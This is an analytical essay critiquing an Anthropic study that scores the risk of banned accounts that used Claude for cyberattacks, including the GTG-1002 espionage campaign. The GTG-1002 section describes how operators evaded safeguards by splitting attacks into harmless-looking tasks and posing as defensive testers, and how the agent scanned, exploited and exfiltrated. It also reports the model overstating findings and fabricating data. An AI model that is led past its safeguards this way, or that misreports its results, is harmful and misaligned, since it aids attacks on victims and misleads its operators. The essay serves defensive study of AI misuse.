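"Vulnerability" is a confusing name for the second part. In security, the word normally means a weakness in the target, such as an outdated server. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards agency NIST, uses it in that sense and rates an attack that meets no vulnerability as very unlikely to do harm. In ARiES, the word refers to Claude, so two people who asked for the same help through the same interface should get the same vulnerability points, even if one was attacking a well-defended bank and the other a school with ten-year-old software.

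Guru and colleagues publish the maximum score for each part but not how the points divide within it. Skill, for example, is one of four factors in the threat part. It would be worth about 9 points if all four counted equally, but it could be worth 5 or 20. They also don't give the size of the bonus for using Claude Code. NIST lets organisations choose their own rule for combining risk ratings, such as a weighted average, but asks them to "make explicit the rules used". Anthropic has done this only for the last step, adding the parts together, so an outsider couldn't work out an account's score even with full access to its history.

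The maximums are also a poor guide to how much each part matters, because a part affects the ranking only if accounts differ on it. If nearly every account got between 25 and 30 points for vulnerability while impact ranged from 0 to 30, impact would affect the ranking far more, despite its lower maximum.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Traditional risk equations multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, on the reasoning that an attack fails and poses no risk if any of the three is zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to identify the accounts that deserve a defender's attention, including those where one of the three is missing or unclear.

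Anthropic describes two hypothetical cases, a beginner who accidentally produces a working exploit and a malicious developer whose malware has no known victim. It doesn't assign points to either, but invented points can show how the method of combining the parts affects the score. One method is to multiply the parts, treating each as a fraction of its maximum. For the beginner, this gives 5/35 × 30/35 × 20/30, which is about 0.08, or 8 out of 100.

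| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with an accidental exploit | 5 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 8 |
| Malware developer, no known victim | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The second account is the better argument for adding the parts of the score instead of multiplying them. Anthropic sees what people ask Claude to do but often can't see what happens afterwards, so an impact of zero may only mean that nobody has found the victim yet. Multiplying would still make the account's total risk zero. The problem may be smaller in practice, because the impact part includes potential consequences, and a real account with working malware would probably get some points for it.

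The first account, the beginner's, is a less persuasive example. Its score of 8 looks low partly because multiplying fractions gives small numbers. An account with half marks on all three parts would score only 12.5. Taking the cube root of the product corrects for this. Half marks then score 50 and the beginner scores 43, which isn't very far from the 55 that adding gives. The choice between adding and multiplying therefore matters mainly for accounts with a part at or near zero.

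The scores measure how concerning a case of misuse is. Guru and colleagues accept that, because the three parts are added together, the scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". High scores on two parts can make up for no points on the third, so the developer with no known victim would rank above an account with 18 points for threat, 18 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, a total of 56, which might belong to a mediocre attacker with real victims. That order suits early detection but would be a bad way to rank attackers by the damage they did.

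The total also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of case. A determined spy who got little help from Claude could score 30 points for threat, 5 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, for the same total of 55 as the beginner. Publishing the three parts separately would avoid this problem.

The spy's score also shows why ARiES doesn't quite measure "uplift", although Guru and colleagues sometimes discuss it as if it does. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it. ARiES doesn't estimate what the attacker could have done without AI. The vulnerability part comes closest to doing so, and investigators are supposed to consider only consequences attributable to AI when they assess impact. But the threat part gives points for intent and skill, which an attacker may have had before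 opening a Claude account.

### Where the tiers begin

Guru and colleagues sort the scores into four tiers (low, medium, high and critical) but don't publish the cut-offs. This is a serious omission because the study's main claim about change over time is that the share of accounts at medium or above rose from 33% to 56%.

The medium tier probably begins somewhere between 45 and 52, if the scores cluster around their average of 46.8, as scores of this kind usually do. The tiers can't be equal bands of 25 points. According to Verizon, under 1% of the 793 accounts in its earlier cut of the data were high or critical, which is at most seven accounts. With equal bands, the average could be at most about 40, even if 56% of accounts had been medium or above all year (44% of accounts at 25 points, 55% at 50 and 1% at 100). The low tier must therefore extend well past 25.

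A cut-off there would fall where scores are most concentrated. If scores typically differ from the average by about 12 points (a guess, since Guru and colleagues don't publish the spread), giving every account two extra points would move about 6% of all accounts from low to medium. So an account's rating of low or medium may depend on small judgements about intent or impact.

This reasoning assumes that Verizon's tiers come from the same scoring, which isn't certain. The tier names are the same, and two of the three signals that Verizon says are behind the ratings, technical sophistication and the platform used, are in ARiES. The third, the number of detection hits, could refer to the safety classifiers. Verizon doesn't mention intent or consequences, but it introduces its list with "such as", so the list may be incomplete. Verizon could be describing ARiES hastily, or an earlier version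 that Anthropic revised before June.

The June figures allow a partial check. Guru and colleagues put 56.1% of the accounts in the second half of the year at medium or above and say that a majority of all accounts were medium, which leaves at most about 6% for high and critical together. The two publications are compatible, though 6% is a much looser limit than 1%. Under either limit, nearly all the accounts rated "medium risk or higher" were medium.

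### Skill and breadth as predictors

To test whether more skilled users posed more risk, Guru and colleagues used skill grades that Claude assigned based on each account's prompts and tool use. The criteria were how much expertise the work required, how able the user seemed, whether the tools were custom-made or widely available, and how deep the capabilities went.

Skill is part of the risk score, so the two would correlate even if skill were unrelated to the score's other parts. Guru and colleagues therefore removed skill from the score and compared it with what remained, finding a correlation of r = 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, which is under 8% in both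 cases. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the more skilled of two randomly chosen accounts would have the higher remaining score about 59% of the time.

The correlation of 0.28 between the skill grades and the rest of the score is weak, but the true one may be stronger. Random errors in grading pull a correlation towards zero. If half of the variation in Claude's skill grades were random error, a true correlation of 0.40 would show up as 0.28. Anthropic also left out accounts with little recorded activity. Many of these were presumably low in both skill and risk, so leaving them out could also have made the correlation look weaker. But the true correlation could be below 0.28 if the skill grades and the rest of the score share errors, for instance because accounts that merely looked alarming got too many points for both skill and intent.

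The grade also combines a person's own skill with the expertise their work required, and AI can make the two differ. A beginner who gets Claude to write advanced malware has little skill, but the work required a lot of expertise. It isn't clear what grade such a person should get, and people like this are the most relevant to the study.

Anthropic disclosed more about a similar exercise in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), published 13 days later. Claude rated the expertise of ordinary users in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The researchers published definitions of the five levels and checked their classifiers against automatically recorded data and a strong reference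 model, which agreed with them on most sessions. Guru and colleagues report no such check for their skill grades.

Among these ordinary users, novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Verified success means that Claude judged the session successful and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic was measuring knowledge of the particular task, not general hacking skill. But if attackers are like other users, the ones who know what they are doing should succeed more often, and ARiES wouldn't show it because it doesn't measure success. The correlation of 0.28 is good evidence that an unskilled account can be as concerning as a skilled one, but not that skill has stopped helping attackers.

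Guru and colleagues also ranked all 832 accounts with and without the skill points. The top six stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.96. They conclude that the skill grades did not produce the group of very high scores, which seems right. The 0.96 is not further evidence that skill is unimportant, because removing any small part of a score leaves the ranking mostly intact. Together, the 0.96 and the 0.28 imply that the skill points vary only about a third as much as the rest of the score. If Claude had assigned them at random with the same spread, the rank correlation would still have been about 0.95.

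A rank correlation of 0.96 across 832 accounts still corresponds to a typical shift of nearly 70 places. This hardly matters for the top six but could for an account near the line between low and medium.

### Points for the interface

The vulnerability part of the score gives more points for Claude Code and the API than for the chat interface, because they make attacks easier to automate. Yet Guru and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in risk among accounts that used only chat, only the API or only agentic coding tools.

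Suppose that using Claude Code added ten points more to an account's score than using chat. If the two groups then had equal totals, the chat users must have scored ten points higher on everything else, and the bonus would have hidden that difference. The requirement for detail could be one reason for such a difference. A chat user had to do quite a lot to leave enough evidence to be classified, so the chat users in the study may be unusually serious cases.

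The bonus may also be too small to detect. The groups were uneven in size, since about 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. The remaining 166 or so include both the chat-only and the API-only accounts. If 80 accounts used only chat and 600 used only Claude Code, with scores again varying by about 12 points, a test would miss a true difference of nearly three points about half the time.

Comparing the groups without the interface points, as Guru and colleagues did for skill, would settle this. Until they do, their finding shows only that the total scores are similar. The wide use of Claude Code better supports their practical point, because a feature that four in five accounts share can't do much to identify the dangerous ones.

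### Lateral movement and circular reasoning

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk account. They report that these accounts scored 10.5 points higher than the rest on average. The published averages imply a gap of 10.3 points, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.

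A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, even with only 54 accounts. It also doesn't depend on the campaign that scored 100. If that campaign is one of the 54, removing it lowers their average only to 55.6. Random coding errors would make the gap look smaller than it is. For example, if 16 of the 54 were mislabeled and otherwise resembled the rest of the sample, the 38 correctly labeled accounts would average nearly 61.

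Lateral movement may itself raise an account's score. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells (hidden programs for controlling a web server) "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". This could mean that an account gets extra points for these techniques, in which case its high score follows from the formula, or only that accounts with these techniques had high scores on average. Their list of what goes into the three parts of the score doesn't mention a weight for each technique, but they do say that the framework scores techniques as well as accounts.

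Even without explicit weights, some circularity is hard to avoid. Someone who is actually moving through a network has a victim, so investigators should give that activity more impact points than malware that may never have left its author's computer. Impact is worth up to 30 points, and a 10-point difference there would produce the whole gap.

This is fine in a tool for deciding which accounts to investigate first, since a risk score should go up when someone is inside a victim's network. But Guru and colleagues also present the result as a discovery, writing that the highest-risk accounts are distinguished by which techniques they ask for, and this is a problem because the design of the score partly determined that result. They removed skill from the total before testing it, explicitly to avoid circularity, but they report no such test for techniques. They could repeat the comparison without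 the impact part of the score, or check whether accounts with lateral movement more often had confirmed victims.

Calling lateral movement the "strongest marker" also needs some care, because Guru and colleagues report a difference in averages for it but correlations for skill and breadth, and these aren't directly comparable. If the scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 10.3-point gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.21, which is lower than the 0.27 for breadth that they call weak. It would be higher than 0.27 only if the standard deviation were below about 9.4 points. The correlation is low because 778 of the 832 accounts have no lateral movement label, and its absence does little to separate the more dangerous of them from the less dangerous. The label can therefore be a useful warning when it appears but a poor way to rank accounts in general.

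### Percentages from a handful of accounts

Guru and colleagues also name five techniques that were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than in the whole sample: remote services, the use of valid accounts, credential dumping, archiving collected data, and web shells. Common activities such as defence evasion, and long-established ones such as targeted phishing emails, were about equally frequent among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts.

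The pattern is plausible, but at least one of the five ratios is based on very few accounts. At most 11 of the 832 accounts, or 1.3%, used Claude for remote services. Guru and colleagues don't say how many accounts they count as "highest-risk". If Verizon's figure of under 1% also applies here, the high and critical tiers contain at most eight accounts. Even one user of remote services among eight would be 12.5%, more than nine times the overall rate. For the ratio to be five or less, the highest-risk group must contain at least 16 accounts, so it probably includes some that Anthropic rated as medium.

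If the group were the top tenth of the sample, or 83 accounts, a ratio between three and five would mean that four or five of them had used remote services. With four, the ratio would be 3.6. If Anthropic had scored one of those four slightly lower, so that it fell outside the group, the ratio would be 2.7. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the 3.6 would run from about 1 to about 7, so remote services may be hardly more common among the riskiest accounts than among the rest. More accounts may have used each of the other four techniques, and more did use lateral movement as a whole, with 54.

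## Whether attackers became more dangerous during the year

Guru and colleagues call the rise in risk their most striking result. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. This increase is too large to be chance, even if one half of the year contained only 100 of the 832 accounts. Its cause is harder to establish, because Anthropic's detection methods, rules and models also changed during the year.

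Guru and colleagues write that the rise suggests AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. Anthropic's news post on the same study is more cautious, calling the rise "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers a greater threat.

### From low to medium

Most of the change was from low risk to medium. More than half of the accounts in the second period were medium, compared with at most 33.5% in the first, so the medium tier grew by at least 16.5 points. It probably grew by close to the full 22.6-point change, because Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) listed so few accounts as high or critical.

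A fairly moderate change in the scores could have produced this rise. Suppose the scores in each half followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The cut-off would then be 0.43 standard deviations above the average in the first half, when 33.5% of accounts exceeded it, and 0.15 below the average in the second half, when 56.1% did. The average would therefore have risen by about 0.58 standard deviations. If one standard deviation were 12 points, which is only a guess, this would be about 7 points on the 100-point scale.

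A shift of that size isn't trivial. A randomly chosen account from the second half would outscore one from the first about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. But the same shift would have looked very different with the cut-off somewhere else:

| Above the cut-off in the first half | Above it in the second half | Gain in points | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.9% | 6.9 | 1.1 |
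| 33.5% | 56.1% | 22.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 14.3% | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The second row has Anthropic's figures, and the others are hypothetical. The line between low and medium happens to be almost exactly where a shift of 0.58 standard deviations produces the largest possible gain in percentage points. The average score for each half would measure the change better, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

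### Changes in technique use

The accounts' uses of Claude changed much less. Guru and colleagues report that occurrences of account discovery rose by 8.9% from the first half to the second, and automated exfiltration (sending out stolen data automatically) rose by 6.2%. Capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. They don't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. They use "percentage points" when discussing the rise in risk, which is weak evidence that these are relative changes.

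Whether capability development fell by 12% or by 12 percentage points makes little difference. If the two halves had equal numbers of accounts, a 12% fall would be from about 73% of accounts to 65%, and a 12-point fall would be from 75% to 63%.

Whether the figures are relative or in percentage points matters a great deal for account discovery. Suppose that a fifth of all accounts had this label and that each half of the year had 416 accounts. A relative rise of 8.9% would take the number from about 80 accounts to 87, which could easily be chance. A rise of 8.9 points would take it from about 65 to 102, which would be hard to explain by chance. The share of accounts with the label is unknown, but it must be below 54.9%, because account discovery isn't among the four most common techniques. Even at 54.9%, a relative rise of 8.9% would be within the range of chance. If the figures are relative,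 the changes in automated exfiltration and phishing are also within that range, and only the fall in capability development is good evidence of a change.

The figures could also be changes in raw counts, not adjusted for the number of accounts in each half. If the first half had 398 accounts and the second had 434, the count for account discovery could rise by about 9% without the technique becoming more common among attackers.

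Guru and colleagues infer from the increases in account discovery and automated exfiltration that the attackers had already got into a network. But someone could get both labels just by writing malware that lists a computer's users and automatically sends out its files.

Anthropic also describes the year as largely stable. The most common techniques and their frequency "didn't change much", the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the later stages of attacks remained much less common than the early ones. Anthropic calls the change in techniques "subtle". This is hard to reconcile with its statement that risk grew mainly among accounts using AI for activities such as lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells.

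Lateral movement can't explain much of the rise. The 54 accounts with that label averaged 10.5 points more than the rest. Even if all of them were among the 416 accounts in the second half, they would have raised that half's average by only about 1.4 points, compared with about 7 in the illustration. Credential dumping and web shells may have contributed more, but much of the increase probably came from parts of the score that don't depend on the choice of technique.

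### Better detection

Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed to the rise. In August 2025, just before the middle of the study, Anthropic (2025) described an operation in which an attacker had used an agentic tool for both technical advice and active help with attacks. In response, the company developed a new classifier and introduced a new detection method to find similar activity faster. If these worked, Anthropic would have caught more attackers who used AI this way in the second half of the study, even if their number had not increased.

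Better detection would need to have had a large effect to account for the whole rise. Suppose the attackers Anthropic could already detect stayed the same in number and risk, and every newly detectable one was at medium risk or above. The new group would then have to make up about 34% of the second half's accounts to raise the share at medium risk or above from 33.5% to 56.1%, and the halves would have had roughly 330 and 500 accounts. If the actual numbers were close to equal, better detection would be a less convincing explanation. It would still be possible, because the researchers selected only some of the banned accounts.

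Detection can also affect the score directly, because the impact part draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers. A more sensitive classifier could give an account from November more points than one from April for the same behaviour. Anthropic could test for this by running the same classifiers on activity from both halves. It could also search the older activity with the newer detectors to see whether it had missed similar attackers in the spring and summer of 2025.

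A chart of risk by month would help too. A sudden jump after Anthropic introduced a new detector would suggest that detection was responsible, while a steady rise that began before August would need another explanation.

The median stayed at 16 techniques per account, which is some evidence against the version of the detection argument in which investigators simply collected more detail about each account in the second half of the year. More detail should also have revealed more techniques per account.

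### Changes in who entered the sample

Anthropic changed its rules at almost the same time, but this is unlikely to explain much of the rise. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section, effective from 15 September 2025, prohibiting malicious activities that compromise computers, networks and infrastructure. A new prohibition could bring a new kind of user into the data, but the *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 2024, already banned most of this behaviour, including gaining unauthorised access to computer systems and generating content for phishing or harmful malware.

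However, the September policy change may have affected how Anthropic sorted its cases. The 2024 policy had no separate section on cyberattacks. It listed unauthorised access under privacy and identity, and malware and phishing under fraud. The study covers accounts that broke the "cyber-related parts" of the policy, and those parts may have been harder to identify before September. If some phishing cases counted as cyber misuse in the first half and as fraud in the second, phishing would appear to decline. Anthropic could rule this out by applying a single definition to all the bans.

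Faster enforcement could have had a similar effect. If Anthropic got quicker at banning people who asked for simple malware, more of them would have left too little evidence to be included in the study, and the remaining accounts would look more dangerous on average. Comparing how many cyber bans the researchers excluded from each half of the year would show whether this happened.

### Coding agents and stronger models

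Misusing Claude Code earns more points than misusing chat, so a shift from chat to Claude Code could raise the scores even if people's intentions and requests stayed the same. But 80% of the accounts over the whole year had misused Claude Code, so if each half of the year had the same number of accounts, that share could have risen at most from 60% to 100%. If Claude Code added 10 points compared with chat, that increase would raise the average score by 4 points, and a more plausible increase from 70% to 90% would raise it by 2.

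Risk did not differ detectably between the interfaces, which also suggests that the effect was small. The best test would be to compare the two halves using only the accounts that worked solely through Claude Code. If their scores rose as much as everyone else's, the spread of coding agents wasn't the cause.

Stronger models are a more plausible explanation, because the vulnerability part of the score depends partly on how much the model can help. Anthropic released stronger versions of Claude during the year, so the same request from the same person could have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. A stronger model is also more likely to produce malware that works, which could raise the impact part of the score.

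Stronger models would make attackers more dangerous even if the attackers themselves had not changed. Publishing the three parts of the score separately for each half of the year would help to distinguish a change in the models from a change in the attackers. An increase mostly in vulnerability would probably reflect stronger models, while an increase mostly in threat, which includes intent and skill, would more likely reflect a change in the attackers. Comparing accounts that used the same version of Claude in both halves would be another check, if there were enough of them.

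### Evidence that the attackers changed

Guru and colleagues' main evidence for a change in the attackers comes from their investigators' observations. They report more specialised actors building exploitation tools, remote access trojans (malware that gives an attacker control of a computer) and infrastructure for directing compromised machines. They also report more people of low or moderate skill using Claude in live operations, which only a much smaller group used to do.

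Investigators who have read the accounts' activity may well notice a change that doesn't show up in the technique labels. But Guru and colleagues don't say how many accounts were involved, and the investigators would have noticed the same thing if their detectors had only become better at finding such people. It would help to know how many low-skilled accounts in each half showed signs of live operations, and how many had a confirmed victim. The second number would be especially informative because a confirmed victim is evidence of actual harm, although better investigation would raise it too.

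Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes further autonomous operations, but the company chose those cases because they were notable, so they can't show a trend among ordinary misusers.

The actual risk probably increased somewhat, because the models became more capable and people who misuse Claude benefit from that like anyone else. But better detection could account for a large part of the 22.6-point rise, and the published figures don't show how much came from each.

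### Whether there were more of them

Guru and colleagues also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% doesn't show this, because a share can rise while the number of accounts falls. If the first half had 521 accounts and the second 311, each would contain about 174 at medium risk or above, so the number of such accounts in the sample rose only if the second half had more than about 311 accounts. It probably did, but that wouldn't show whether the number of attackers outside the sample, of whom there are many, also grew.

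The growth of the dataset doesn't support the claim either. Verizon's version of the dataset had 793 accounts from 11 months, an average of 72 a month. The June study had 832 from 12 months, only 39 more. If the only change was an extra month of new accounts, that month added little more than half the monthly average.

This isn't good evidence of a decline. Investigators may not have finished with the most recent accounts when the researchers assembled the data, and Anthropic may have changed the dataset in other ways besides adding a month. One of Verizon's charts includes 9,897 technique observations, while the June study has 13,873. If the 39 additional accounts made up the whole difference, they would average 102 observations each, yet Verizon describes accounts with 40 or 50 techniques as extreme. Either Verizon's chart left out some observations or Anthropic recoded many of the accounts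 between the two publications. If it recoded them, it may also have added or removed accounts from earlier months.

A monthly count of all cyber bans would be a better measure than the size of a selected sample, but it would partly reflect changes in Anthropic's enforcement and in the number of people using Claude. For example, Anthropic (2026) reported nearly eight times as many bans for violations of every kind in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, but misuse is unlikely to have grown that fast.

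## The espionage campaign that technique counts did not explain

The highest-scoring case in the study is GTG-1002, a hacking group that Anthropic describes as Chinese and state-sponsored. Guru and colleagues scored it 100 out of 100, and their argument that orchestration makes attackers dangerous depends mostly on this case.

The fullest account of the campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them. Anthropic doesn't explain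 how it linked the group to the Chinese state, and MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus".

### What the agent did

The group wrote software that connected several instances of Claude Code to standard security tools. It split its attacks into small tasks that could each look legitimate, such as checking whether a password works, and its operators posed as employees of real cybersecurity companies doing defensive tests. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually exposed the group.

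Once a person had given it a target, the agent mapped the organisation's systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. Inside a network, it collected login credentials, worked out which systems each one gave access to, and used them to get further in. It then searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. It worked on several targets at once and kept separate records for each. Its notes let the operators resume after an interruption or pass the work to someone else, and Anthropic has evidence that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

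The study's best-known figure concerns malware, but the group behind its most serious case needed very little of its own. It relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate testers also use, and the software it built mainly connected those tools to Claude. MITRE's list of the group's techniques includes developing exploits (T1587.004) but not developing malware (T1587.001). Guru and colleagues name only three of the 30 techniques they found, so GTG-1002 may or may not be one of the 560 malware cases.

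### What people decided

People chose the target organisations. They also approved the step from scanning a network to attacking it, the use of stolen login details to reach further systems, and the final selection of data to take. Guru and colleagues add that a person directed the last download. Anthropic gives two examples of how the work was divided, with rough times:

| Task | Agent's time | Person's time | What the person approved |
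|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | The break-in |
| Searching and copying a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | Which data to take out |

These approvals make some of Guru and colleagues' wording look too strong. The researchers want ATT&CK to cover "AI-directed execution with no human intervention" and the autonomous selection of targets. GTG-1002 isn't a clear example of either, because its operators stepped in at the most important points and picked the victims themselves. The agent did select targets in a narrower sense, by deciding which systems to examine inside a network.

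According to Anthropic, Claude also "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its claims carefully, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The times in the table are hard to reconcile with careful checking, because nobody can thoroughly check several hours of work in ten minutes. Perhaps Anthropic counted only the final approval, or the two examples went unusually smoothly, or the operators trusted the agent more than they should have. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate, which would help show how much labour the agent saved. Errors also vary in how long they take to detect. Trying a password takes seconds, but finding out whether a supposedly secret document is already public could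 take much longer.

### What "80 to 90%" could mean

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based this estimate on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, but doesn't say what it counted as a unit of work.

The estimate doesn't seem to be based on time. Measured by time, people did only 3 to 5% of the work in the table's two examples, if the shorter times are paired with each other and the longer times are too. The estimate may include other human work, such as choosing targets and checking results. If Anthropic counted actions instead, the percentage would depend heavily on how finely it divided them, since one approval by a person can lead to hundreds of small steps by the agent.

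An estimate of this kind should also be compared with how much of a typical intrusion was already automated. Attackers have used automated tools for decades, and an ordinary network scanner can send thousands of requests unattended. If software already does most of the individual actions, a figure of 80 to 90% is less surprising than it sounds. A model deciding which actions to take would be new.

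Anthropic has stronger evidence of how fast the operation ran than of who made the decisions. It reports thousands of requests at peak times, with several operations per second, and treats this as proof that the model was working autonomously. That rate proves that nobody was typing each request, but a simple script could have sent them. Anthropic also notes that the model took in far more data than it wrote, which would fit with analysing stolen files. A person who submitted large files and asked for short summaries would produce the same imbalance, though not at that speed.

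Guru and colleagues added more relevant details in June 2026. They describe the agent choosing what to probe next without waiting for an operator, and changing its approach when it found unexpected systems. A fixed script can't do much of that. But they don't publish any of the sessions, so an outsider can't tell how often this happened or how good the agent's choices were.

It's also unclear how much of the orchestration Claude did. Anthropic first writes that the group used Claude to break attacks into tasks and give them to other instances of Claude. The next paragraph describes Claude as an "execution engine within a larger automated system", whose logic keeps track of the attack, moves it from one phase to the next and combines the results. Both could be true of different levels of the system. But if conventional code controlled the order of the phases, then the group's programmers were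 responsible for much of the orchestration, and another group couldn't reproduce it just by getting access to Claude Code.

### The missing technical indicators

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report within days of its publication in November 2025. Kevin Beaumont objected that it had no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own records. He also expected existing defences to catch the open-source tools that the group had used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the technology site Ars Technica that he found it hard to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

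Beaumont was right that the 13-page report contains no indicators, so an organisation that suspects it was among the 30 targets, but that Anthropic didn't contact, can't use the report to find out. Anthropic says it informed the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Guru and colleagues write that the company continues to share technical indicators with partners in government and industry. This is a reasonable way to protect the victims, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's account.

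Publishing indicators would have helped confirm that the attacks took place, and perhaps who was behind them, but would have done little to show how autonomous the attacks were. A victim's records show which commands arrived and when, but not whether they were produced by a person or a model. The evidence for that is in the accounts' sessions with Claude, which Anthropic holds. To check the 80 to 90% figure, an independent reviewer would need a sample of those sessions and a definition of what counts as one piece of work.

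Tentler's doubt is easier to answer. Anthropic itself reported that the agent invented results and that the group got into only a handful of about 30 targets, and it never claimed that the model worked reliably. The operators also worked hard to disguise their requests and build software around the model, and most people who try to get Claude to hack something presumably don't. Later attacks run by agents have made the basic claim much easier to believe than it was in 2025.

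Anthropic stood to benefit from the story, since it argues in the same report that the abilities behind the attack also make Claude crucial for defence. But a company gains little by admitting that spies used its product to break into government agencies, or that they got past its safeguards with a false story about defensive testing. The campaign very probably happened much as Anthropic described it. The 80 to 90% figure deserves less confidence and is best treated as a rough estimate by the only party that has seen the data.

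### Whether orchestration explains the score

GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues therefore conclude that orchestration, not the number of techniques, explains why this group was so dangerous.

The first half of the argument is sound, because a few low-risk accounts with more than 30 techniques are enough to show that a long list of techniques doesn't make an attacker dangerous. But GTG-1002 wasn't quite ordinary. Its 30 techniques are nearly twice the median of 16, and even if 80 other accounts had a similar profile, they would be less than a tenth of the sample. The comparison may also be uneven. Anthropic banned more than one account during the investigation, and if Guru and colleagues combined those accounts into a single profile, they compared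 a group's techniques with those of individual accounts.

An analyst who looked at the individual techniques had a good chance of noticing GTG-1002, though Guru and colleagues are right that counting techniques would miss it and that looking at broad tactics wouldn't help much either. They name three techniques that GTG-1002 used. One is a form of remote services, which fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts used, so sorting the accounts by that label would have put GTG-1002 in a very small group. GTG-1002 also used lateral movement, which Guru and colleagues found to be the strongest marker of high risk.

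The second half of the argument, that orchestration explains the score, is much weaker. A score of 100 requires full marks on all three parts, including impact, and orchestration is not one of the published criteria. If the same group had attacked the same victims through Claude Code but typed every instruction by hand, its intent, skill, efforts to avoid detection and points for the interface would have been the same. Its impact could have been the same too, if it had still broken into government agencies. It might have lost some points because the model contributed less, but it would probably still have scored at or near the top.

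The group's other features explain its score of 100 at least as well. GTG-1002 was well funded, chose valuable targets and got into some of them. Guru and colleagues studied it closely because it scored highest, so it was bound to be extreme in several ways, and a single case can't show which of them mattered.

A proper test would need the rest of the sample, but Guru and colleagues don't say how many other accounts had built scaffolding that let an agent link several stages of an attack. If 50 had, and their scores were about average, orchestration would be no better a sign of danger than the number of techniques. If their scores were far above average even without the points for impact, the case for orchestration as a warning sign would be much stronger. Anthropic could use its records to have analysts rate every account for autonomy without seeing its score, then check whether the more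 autonomous accounts had more confirmed victims than others with similar skill.

### Why orchestration could still matter

A better argument for taking orchestration seriously, which doesn't depend on the score, is that it saves operators time. In Anthropic's first example, a person spends at most ten minutes on a break-in that takes the agent up to four hours. At that rate, one operator could approve 48 break-ins in an eight-hour day, while someone doing the work by hand at the agent's speed would manage two. The real advantage must have been smaller, since the operators had to deal with false results and the group succeeded only a handful of times. But even a fraction of it would let a small team target many more organisations than before.

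An ATT&CK profile doesn't reflect this. A group that uses 30 techniques against one company gets the same profile as a group that uses them against 30 companies. Part of what the technique count left out about GTG-1002 is the number of targets, which investigators can record without new vocabulary for AI, as they can speed. Guru and colleagues could have reported the number of targets and the time from first scan to break-in for each account, where they knew them. These measures might have separated the dangerous accounts better than a label for autonomy.

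Orchestration may also matter for less capable attackers. GTG-1002's operators could presumably have done most of the work by hand, only more slowly. A beginner couldn't, so an agent that picks the next step would give them an ability they lacked. Anthropic expects less experienced groups to be able to run attacks like this one. GTG-1002's reliance on freely available tools supports that prediction, but its use of custom software counts against it, at least until somebody shares such software or a model can write it on request.

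### The case for new ATT&CK categories

Guru and colleagues want to add categories to ATT&CK for an agent's orchestration and decisions, which had no IDs in version 18. ATT&CK does have techniques for collecting data automatically and for exfiltrating it automatically. MITRE assigned the first of these, T1119, to GTG-1002 because the group had Claude Code gather and process large amounts of data without human direction. But a ten-line script that copies every document on a computer could get the same label, so the label doesn't distinguish an agent's judgement from ordinary automation.

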